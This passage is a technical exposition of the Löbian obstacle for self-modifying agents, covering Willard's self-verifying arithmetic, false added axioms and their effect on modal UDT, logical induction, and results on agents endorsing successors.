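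MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation ran into difficulties that were not apparent from the theory, mainly because HOL allows a single definition to apply to many types. Fallenstein took this as a reason not to study self-modification only on paper. The next planned step was to build a set of toy agents inside HOL. In comments published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, MIRI described that work as slow going because of HOL's rough edges.

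### Theories that prove their own consistency

Dan Willard weakened arithmetic enough that a consistent theory can prove its own consistency. Such a theory has an axiom stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from its axioms, including this one. Stephen Kleene had shown how to write such a self-referential sentence. Adding such an axiom to PA produces an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem.

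Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, describes theories that can prove their own consistency. They treat addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers, so "x times y is z" is a statement that may be true or false, and the theory need not have an axiom stating that every two numbers have a product.

Products matter because they grow so quickly. If we start from 2, doubling n times gives a number with n + 2 binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with 2ⁿ + 1. So a theory that assumes all products exist has short proofs that enormous numbers exist. Gödel's argument relies on large numbers because it converts a proof into a longer proof about that proof, which must also have a code. If the theory can't prove that this code exists, the argument may fail.

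How much arithmetic has to go depends on which kind of proof the consistency statement covers. Willard's results, with earlier ones by Pudlák and Solovay, put the boundary as follows:

- Some theories that assume that all sums exist, but not all products, prove that they are consistent for semantic tableaux. This is a method of proof that lacks the rule of inferring B from A and A → B.
- Natural theories that assume that all products exist cannot prove even this.
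- For ordinary proofs, which do use the rule, natural theories cannot prove their own consistency if they assume merely that every number has a successor. Some theories without that assumption can.

Many of Willard's theories still prove all the Π1 theorems of PA, when these are written with relations for addition and multiplication. They are weaker at proving statements about what exists. For example, a program that runs x rounds of x steps each stops for every x, but an agent that cannot prove that x times x always exists cannot prove this.

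Such an agent can prove that its copy reasons in a consistent theory, which no agent that reasons in PA can do for its own copy. But this proof is of limited use, because the argument that a consistent theory's Π1 theorems are true combines two proofs into a contradiction, and that step is not straightforward without modus ponens, the rule that infers B from A and A → B. The agent may therefore know that its copy will never prove 0 = 1 and still be unable to rely on what the copy proves about their goal.

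Willard claims only a partial exception to Gödel's theorem, and describes the axiom as an "almost instinctive form of faith" in the theory's own consistency. His motivation is that people seem to need some confidence in their own consistency to think at all, although they have not proved it.

### The price of each construction

An agent that does not depend on proofs could avoid these choices. Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and two co-authors sketch first results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. For agents that do act on proofs, the constructions compare as follows:

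| Construction | What the parent can rely on | Suitable goals | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's sequence | everything the next theory proves | any goal, but without a guarantee that the proofs are true | every theory proves that ZF is inconsistent, and agents may put tasks off forever |
| Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence | Π1 theorems of the next theory | something never happens, or happens before a deadline | no reliance on proofs that something happens eventually |
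| Sequence of 1-consistent theories | Π2 theorems of the next theory | also "eventually" and "every request gets an answer" | very long waits for the axioms, and no extension to Σ2 goals |
| Parametric polymorphism | what the same theory proves, with κ lowered by one | safety for κ steps | no new theorems about ordinary numbers |
| Model polymorphism in HOL | inner proofs that assume one inaccessible cardinal fewer | safety for t updates | the designer assumes any finite number of inaccessible cardinals |
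| Willard's theories | the theory's own consistency, for some kinds of proof | few, since consistency alone may not make the copy's proofs usable | no assumption that all products exist, and sometimes none that every number has a successor |

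## When the added axiom is false

Every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves the false sentence "ZF is inconsistent", yet none of them proves a contradiction. So a false axiom can go unnoticed in a theory that otherwise works. The optimality theorem for modal UDT assumes that the added axiom is true. If it is false, the harm depends mostly on how complex the false sentence is.

### Contradictions and hidden errors

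Adding a false Π1 axiom to PA produces an inconsistent theory, because PA can refute the axiom by calculation. Consistency statements are Π1, so if a designer adds Con(S) to PA for some strong set theory S, and S turns out to be inconsistent, the agent's theory is inconsistent too, even though PA alone is consistent.

A false Σ1 axiom can make some proofs unreliable without making the theory inconsistent. In PA plus ¬Con(PA), for example, an agent can still rely on a proof that something never happens, but not on a proof that a search succeeds.

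Hamkins (2025), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, recalls that PA plus ¬Con(PA) is equiconsistent with PA, meaning that PA proves each consistent if the other is. PA plus Con(PA) has strictly greater consistency strength. A designer choosing between the two sentences only to minimise the risk of contradiction would therefore add ¬Con(PA), which is false.

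Extending a theory by its Gödel sentence can also add a false axiom. A Gödel sentence of T is one that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability in T. Assadi and Salehi (2020), in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, show that the common argument that such a sentence must be true because it is unprovable requires more than the consistency of T. For example, if T is PA plus ¬Con(PA), every false Π1 sentence is a Gödel sentence of T, including 0 = 1. T proves both that 0 = 1 is false and that 0 = 1 is provable in T, so it proves that 0 = 1 is equivalent to its own unprovability.

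More complex falsehoods are harder to find. Gödel's 1931 paper replaced the assumption of soundness with one he called ω-consistency. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula φ, it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but also proves that some number does not satisfy φ. PA plus ¬Con(PA) fails this test, because it proves of each particular number that it codes no contradiction, and also that some number does code one. Gödel described ω-consistency as much weaker than soundness but did not show why. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, gives a proof that goes back to Kreisel:

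1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a Σ3 sentence κ equivalent to "PA plus κ is ω-inconsistent".
2. Adding a true Σ3 sentence to an ω-consistent theory gives another ω-consistent theory.
3. If κ were true, PA plus κ would therefore be ω-consistent, and κ would be false. So κ is false.
4. Since κ is false, PA plus κ is ω-consistent.

Salehi also shows that every Π3 theorem of an ω-consistent theory is true. So if an agent that reasons in PA plus κ proves that a search will succeed or that a request will be answered, it is right. Any false sentence it proves is at least as complex as κ, which amounts to the claim that PA is ω-inconsistent.

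Some false axioms do no harm to an agent with simple goals. *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) constructs a Σ2 sentence φ such that adding either φ or ¬φ to PA proves no new Boolean combinations of Σ1 sentences. One of the two must be false. In a modal decision problem, every implication that modal UDT tries to prove is such a combination, so neither sentence lets the agent prove an implication that PA can't already prove. A designer who added the false one would see no difference unless a payoff depended on something more complex.

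### What a ladder inherits from its base

Climbing the consistency ladder from a Σ1-sound theory is safe, provided that the ordinal notation is well-ordered. The reason is that a true Π1 axiom cannot introduce a false Σ1 theorem:

1. Let T be Σ1-sound and let π be a true Π1 sentence. Suppose that T plus π proves a Σ1 sentence σ.
2. Then T proves "¬π or σ", which is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence.
3. T is Σ1-sound, so "¬π or σ" is true. Since π is true, σ is true.

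If a theory T is Σ1-sound, it is consistent, so Con(T) is a true Π1 sentence and T plus Con(T) is also Σ1-sound. Limit stages only collect earlier axioms, so every stage built from a Σ1-sound base theory is Σ1-sound. The designer's risk therefore lies in the base theory and the notation. If the first consistency statement is safe because the base theory is Σ1-sound, later ones add no risk.

Reflection requires a stronger assumption about the base. Łełyk and Walsh express reflection for Σn sentences, or n-consistency, as a single Πn+1 sentence, so repeating the argument above for it requires a base that is Σn+1-sound, meaning that every Σn+1 sentence it proves is true. Full uniform reflection covers all levels, so the argument requires a base with no false theorems.

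The theory U, which is PA plus the negation of PA's 1-consistency, shows the difference between adding consistency statements and adding reflection. Its extra axiom is a false Σ2 sentence. PA plus a true Π1 sentence never proves PA's 1-consistency, so U is consistent with every true Π1 sentence and is therefore Σ1-sound. One can add consistency statements to U along any well-ordered notation without reaching a contradiction. But adding uniform reflection for U just once proves PA's 1-consistency, which contradicts U's extra axiom.

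A base that is consistent but not Σ1-sound can become inconsistent even on the consistency ladder. Let T be PA plus ¬Con(PA). Con(T) is true, but it implies Con(PA) because T extends PA, so adding it to T contradicts the axiom ¬Con(PA). An agent that uses T already proves some false Σ1 sentences, and after adding Con(T) it can prove anything.

The collapse can come much later. One example is PA plus the false axiom □¹⁰⁰⁰⊥, which states that PA+999 is inconsistent. The axiom holds at ranks 0 to 999. The consistency statement of the resulting theory fails at rank 0 and holds at every higher rank, so adding it leaves ranks 1 to 999. Each further consistency statement removes the lowest remaining rank. After 999 additions only rank 999 is left, and the theory is still consistent. The thousandth addition removes that rank and makes the theory inconsistent, with no warning to a designer who had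 made the first 999 without trouble.

### A decision that depends on the false axiom

Suppose action 1 pays 100 if PA is inconsistent and loses 1,000 otherwise, while action 2 always pays 50. PA is consistent, so the agent should take action 2. Modal UDT searches for the outcomes in the order 100, 50, −1,000, and for each outcome it tries action 1 first. Its choices by rank are:

| Rank | Agent in PA | Agent in PA+1 | Agent in PA plus ¬Con(PA) |
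|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 1 | action 1 |
| 1 | action 1 | action 1 | action 1 |
| 2 and up | action 2 | action 2 | action 1 |

At rank 0, every search succeeds, so the PA agent takes action 1. Since □⊥ holds there, action 1 yields 100. The agent therefore finds the same proof at rank 1, where □⊥ is false and action 1 loses 1,000. From rank 2 on, this proof is no longer available and the agent takes action 2. The PA+1 agent eventually makes the same choice, and both receive 50.

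The agent that reasons in PA plus ¬Con(PA) assumes exactly the condition under which action 1 yields 100. It proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 100" in a couple of steps, takes action 1 and loses 1,000. Each step of its reasoning is valid. Modal UDT checks the best outcomes first, which works well when its theory is sound but makes matters worse here, because the agent stops searching as soon as the false axiom lets it prove that an action leads to a very good outcome.

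An agent with an inconsistent theory also takes action 1, but it would do so whatever the payoffs were. It always searches first for a proof that action 1, the first on its list, leads to the best outcome. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the search succeeds and the agent takes action 1 without searching further.

The agent's run looks normal, because a sound agent also finds a proof on its first attempt and acts on it when its first action is the best one. A designer could have the agent search for a contradiction before each decision, which would expose an inconsistent theory if the search had no time limit. With a limit, the agent might act sensibly for years because the shortest harmful proof is too long to find, then go wrong when faster hardware lets it find that proof.

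PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so a search for contradictions never exposes it. But it proves its own inconsistency, which no Σ1-sound theory does. An agent could treat such a proof as a warning. This check would miss the theory U above, because U is Σ1-sound and its false axiom is more complex than Σ1.

### Trusted systems that failed

Experts have several times trusted axioms that turned out to be contradictory. Gottlob Frege set out to derive arithmetic from logic in *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik*, whose first volume appeared in 1893. One of his axioms, Basic Law V, states that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. In June 1902, while the second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the extension whose members are all the extensions that are not members of themselves. The contradiction is that this extension is a member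 of itself exactly when it is not.

W. V. Quine published a system in *Mathematical Logic* in 1940, long after the paradoxes had made logicians cautious. Within two years, J. Barkley Rosser used it to derive the Burali-Forti paradox, a contradiction about the ordinal of all ordinals. Hao Wang later repaired the system.

Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, including itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction in the theory. Martin-Löf had already given a proof that every computation in the system ends, which would have implied consistency, but the proof relied on assumptions much like those it was meant to support. The case illustrates that a consistency proof is only as reliable as the principles it uses.

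Set theory supplies an example closer to the axioms in question. In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt proposed a very large cardinal defined from a map of the whole universe of sets into itself that moves at least one set but preserves the truth of every formula. Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that no such map exists, assuming the axiom of choice. Anyone who had added to PA the consistency of "ZFC with a Reinhardt cardinal" would have added a false Π1 sentence, and the resulting theory would have been inconsistent.

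Proof checkers have also accepted proofs of false statements, usually because of errors in the code rather than the logic. In Coq, a fast evaluation routine once mishandled data types with more than 255 constructors, which let users prove a false statement. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found that Isabelle/HOL accepted circular combinations of definitions that led to a contradiction. A team that verified a version of Coq's core checker reported that people had found about one critical bug a year. An agent built as a program would face this kind of risk even if its axioms were true.

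These cases are weak evidence against PA. The failed systems were new, and most of them let some very large collection, type or map apply to everything, including itself. Critics found the contradictions within about ten years, while mathematicians have used the basic laws of PA for more than a century. Gentzen's consistency proof and the construction of the natural numbers in set theory, which gives PA a model, also support PA's consistency.

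The record includes only contradictions that someone found, so it would not include a false axiom that leads to no contradiction. The failure to find a contradiction in PA is evidence that PA is consistent, not that it is sound. The case for its soundness is that its axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers. The record also can't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the trusted systems in which no contradiction has been found.

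### Weighing the gain against the risk

Suppose a designer estimates that an agent will face 1,000 decisions and will need a new axiom to find the best action in ten of them. If the axiom is true, the agent gains 50 each time it needs the axiom, or 500 in total. In the other 990 decisions, it does equally well without the axiom.

If the axiom is false, the loss depends on the kind of error. A false axiom that misleads the agent only in those ten decisions, at a cost of 1,000 each, loses 10,000. An axiom that makes the theory inconsistent affects all the decisions, because the agent then takes the first action on its list every time. At 1,000 per decision this loses a million. The axiom is worth adding if the chance that it is false lies below a break-even point, at which the expected gain and the expected loss are equal:

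| What happens if the axiom is false | Total loss | Break-even chance of falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The agent errs in the ten decisions | 10,000 | about 1 in 21 |
| The theory is inconsistent and the agent errs every time | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| The theory is inconsistent and one decision can lose a billion | about 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 2 million |

Adding Con(PA) can do new harm only if PA is consistent but proves some false sentence. If PA is inconsistent, the agent fails with or without the new axiom. If PA is sound, the axiom is true and PA+1 is sound. The chance of new harm is therefore smaller than the chance that something is wrong with PA. Someone who puts the chance that PA is consistent but proves a false sentence at one in a million should expect to lose at most 1 in the second row's case, against an expected gain of almost 500.

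Further steps along a well-ordered notation share this one risk, but a step to a different kind of axiom, such as the consistency of a set theory with a newly proposed cardinal, has a risk of its own. The last row is a problem for any axiom, because the calculation there depends on whether the chance of error is one in a million or one in ten million, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish the two.

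### Limiting what a false axiom can do

A simple precaution is to put a harmless action first on the agent's list, so that the agent always takes that action if its theory is inconsistent. The optimality theorem holds for any order of the actions, so this doesn't lower the payoff of an agent with sufficiently strong true axioms on a provably extensional problem. In the example above, with action 2 first, the agent with an inconsistent theory now gets 50. The agent using PA plus ¬Con(PA) still loses 1,000, because it proves that the safe action yields only 50 and then that the risky one yields 100.

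An agent could instead try weaker theories first, running the whole modal UDT search in PA and consulting a stronger theory only if that search fails. In the example, it finds a PA proof that action 2 yields 50 and never uses the false axiom. But the same rule gives up much of the benefit of a true axiom. In the bet on the consistency of PA, for example, the agent would act on its PA proof that action 2 loses and never consult PA+1.

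The agent could instead search both theories for a proof of the best outcome before moving on to the next outcome, which is closer in spirit to escalating modal UDT. It would then win that bet. In the present example, however, it would fail to prove in PA that any action pays 100, find a proof in PA plus ¬Con(PA), and lose 1,000. An extra axiom can improve a choice only if it can override a proof of a worse outcome, and a false axiom can override such a proof in the same way.

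Keeping the added axiom out of high-stakes steps is more promising where the designer can identify those steps. The agent might, for example, need a proof in PA for any action that could lose more than 100, and accept proofs from a stronger theory for the rest. It would then reject action 1, but it would also reject good high-stakes actions, such as flipping an important switch that works only if PA is consistent.

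PrudentBot has this structure, since it uses its stronger theory only to check how the opponent plays against DefectBot. If that theory were inconsistent, every opponent would pass the check, and PrudentBot would behave like FairBot. It would get 2 instead of 3 against CooperateBot, but no opponent could exploit it.

Hamkins studies "cautious" enumerations of set theories, which list the usual axioms but take into account any unsoundness discovered along the way. An agent's program might, for example, stop adding axioms once it derives a contradiction from those already listed. If the axioms are consistent, it lists all of them. This limits the damage from an inconsistent theory after the contradiction is found, but not the damage from earlier decisions, and it does nothing about errors that never produce a contradiction.

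### Holding a probability instead of an axiom

These safeguards all treat an axiom as something the agent either has or lacks. An agent could instead assign a probability to Con(PA) and weight the payoffs by it. If q is its probability that PA is inconsistent, action 1 in the example is worth 100q − 1,000(1 − q), which exceeds 50 only if q is above about 95%. An agent that merely suspected PA was inconsistent would take action 2.

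Ordinary probability theory gives no method for finding such a number, because it assigns every logical truth probability 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them each day, while a slower process lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. The paper treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

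As a result, if PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's probability never settles on 0 or 1. The proof uses a trader who starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell to 0, the trader would keep buying shares. PA never rules out that these shares will pay, so the trader's possible profit would grow without limit, which the definition forbids.

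Con(PA) is such a sentence, and Garrabrant and colleagues stress that its limiting probability need not even be high. They do prove that an inductor comes to trust PA in a more limited sense. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, so an inductor based on PA can come to trust ZFC in this sense, if ZFC is consistent.

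An algorithm that presumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would also satisfy those two theorems. Logical inductors do better than that algorithm on inconsistent theories. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent also approaches 1, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to have been found by then. An agent with a fixed list of axioms cannot make this kind of judgement.

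Remaining doubt about Con(PA) can make an agent refuse a bet it would win. Suppose a bet gains 100 if PA is consistent and loses 1,000 if not, and refusing it gains nothing. The agent should accept only if its probability for Con(PA) is above about 91%. An inductor whose probability settled at 80% would refuse this bet forever, whereas an agent in PA+1 would accept it and win. If the bet concerned only contradictions with at most f(n) symbols, the inductor would accept it from some day on.

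The designer can remove the doubt by conditioning the inductor on Con(PA), which gives a logical inductor for PA+1. Conditioning on ¬Con(PA) instead gives an equally valid logical inductor for PA plus ¬Con(PA). The method lets a designer remain undecided between the two axioms, but it doesn't make choosing one any easier.

Logical inductors also trust their own later beliefs, in a sense. Roughly, conditional on later giving φ a probability above p, an inductor now gives φ a probability of at least about p. This resembles a reflection axiom, with "will be thought likely" in place of "is provable". Löb's theorem does not rule out this trust, because it is only approximate.

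The approximation matters for self-referential sentences. Let φ state that the inductor's later probability for φ will be below 50%. If the inductor now supposes that this later probability will be exactly 50%, it can conclude that φ is false, so it should not defer to its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that exact access to later probabilities would let the present inductor outperform them on such sentences. The theorem therefore gives the inductor only approximate access to them. If the inductor is told that the later probability will be very close to 50%, it also gives φ a probability of about 50%.

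Logical induction is still far from a complete repair for agents that act on proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. Its guarantees hold eventually, with poor bounds on when, so an agent facing an important choice on day 100 cannot tell from them whether its probabilities are reliable yet.

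### Endorsing a successor without a proof

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport study how agents that maximise expected utility make decisions about successors. These agents can take ordinary actions and self-modifying actions, which force a particular choice later. They say an agent trusts its later self if it never strictly prefers to force that choice. They sketch three theorems for versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

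Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, a complete list of responses to possible observations, in one calculation. The theorem assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, including what it forces itself to do. Every self-modifying policy then has a counterpart that behaves identically without self-modification and has the same expected utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer the modification. The result is correct but has little bearing on trust, since the agent has already decided everything and leaves no reasoning to its later self.

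An agent that chooses separately at each observation does leave some decisions to its later self, but its choices can fail to coordinate. In one example, the agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. The second theorem assumes that the agent faces no such coordination problem. The paper describes this as unsatisfactory, because the agent's trust then comes from the assumption rather than from knowledge of how it decides.

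In the third theorem, the agent knows how its later self will decide but not what it will decide, which meets the Vingean principle much better. A modification may change only one response and may not force further modifications. The crucial assumption is that the agent expects "whatever action turns out to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best specific action. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admits that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

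That assumption partly takes the place of a reflection axiom, and it can be false in a similar way. Suppose a modification would force a particular later action worth 8, and the agent declines it because it expects its later self to find something worth 10. If the later self instead chooses something worth 5, the modification would have helped. More generally, the theorems show only that an agent does not want to change, and the agent may still be wrong. For example, an agent certain that PA is inconsistent could satisfy the assumptions and endorse successors that were just as certain.

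*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption. It first allows the agent's estimate for its later choice to fall short by some amount ε. Following the original proof step by step, it finds that the agent then prefers a self-modification by at most ε, so the error does not grow. It then argues that a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero, provided that the agent learns the true value of every relevant pair of present and later actions, and that further conditions hold on how those actions depend on each other. The agent cannot learn this way from a mistake it can make only once.

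Demski and colleagues propose building on logical induction. They see an obstacle in that an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory produced a version of the decision theory that Demski considers poor, and it did not yield a theorem about successors.

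Demski has since turned to agents that do update on what they learn. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a model with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents AI progress, and the problem is to say when one should trust the other.
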